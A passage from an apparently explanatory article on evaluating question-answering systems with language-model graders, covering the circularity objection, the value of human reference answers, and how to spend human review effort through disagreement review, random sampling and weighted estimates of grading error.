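A second reply, which matters more for question answering, is that a human-written reference already supplies information from outside the model. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), an early statement of the circularity objection, noted that the grader might have access to more facts than the system. Soboroff likewise allows models to create judgments if they have relevant information that the systems lack. A reference is that kind of information, because a developer could build the same grading model into a system and the system would still lack the reference answers. Outside information may also weaken self-preference. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) gave graders the source text for each answer and found no robust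 evidence that they broadly missed errors planted in answers from their own model.

For short answers with a correct human reference, the second reply largely answers the objection. The quality of the references then limits how accurate the grading can be, as it would for people grading against them. The objection is stronger when a model writes the references, when there are no references, or when a long answer contains claims missing from the reference.

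### Where to spend human effort

People can check the reference answers, grade a random sample of the systems' answers, or review cases where graders disagree. Each reference needs checking only once, however many systems are tested, but checking references doesn't show how often the grader misreads an answer.

Reviewing the answers on which two graders disagree finds the most grading errors per hour. Suppose one grader is wrong on 60 of 1,000 answers, and a second makes 40 of the same mistakes and 30 others. They disagree on 50 answers, and reviewing those would reveal 20 of the first grader's errors. A random sample of 50 would reveal about three.

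Those 20 errors don't give the true error rate of 6%, though, because they make up 40% of the reviewed answers and 2% of all the answers. Reviewers never see the 40 shared mistakes, just as the tiebreaker never sees them when graders vote. Shared mistakes may be common. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three models judging legal reasoning agreed with each other far more than three people did, but their scores followed a different pattern from the people's. The gap between models and people also depends on the criterion. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the same models and people judged the same items from a set of questions about culture. Agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement between people on task quality, but only 58% and 66% as high on two more subjective criteria.

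Only a random sample gives an unbiased error rate directly, because errors appear in it, on average, as often as in the whole test. The estimate can still be imprecise. Three errors in 50 answers are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 17%. People should also grade the sample without seeing the model's verdicts, since the TREC assessors who saw GPT-4o's labels agreed with them much more often.

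Evaluators can combine the two approaches by reviewing all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, then weighting the results. In the example, 40 of the 950 agreements are errors, so a random sample of 100 agreements would contain about four. Adding the 20 errors found among the disagreements gives an estimate of 20 + 950 × 0.04 = 58 errors, close to the true 60. The weighting works only if the evaluator knows each answer's chance of selection. Most versions of PPI also require the evaluator to fix the sampling rule in advance, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), although newer ones let the evaluator choose what to label next based on earlier results.
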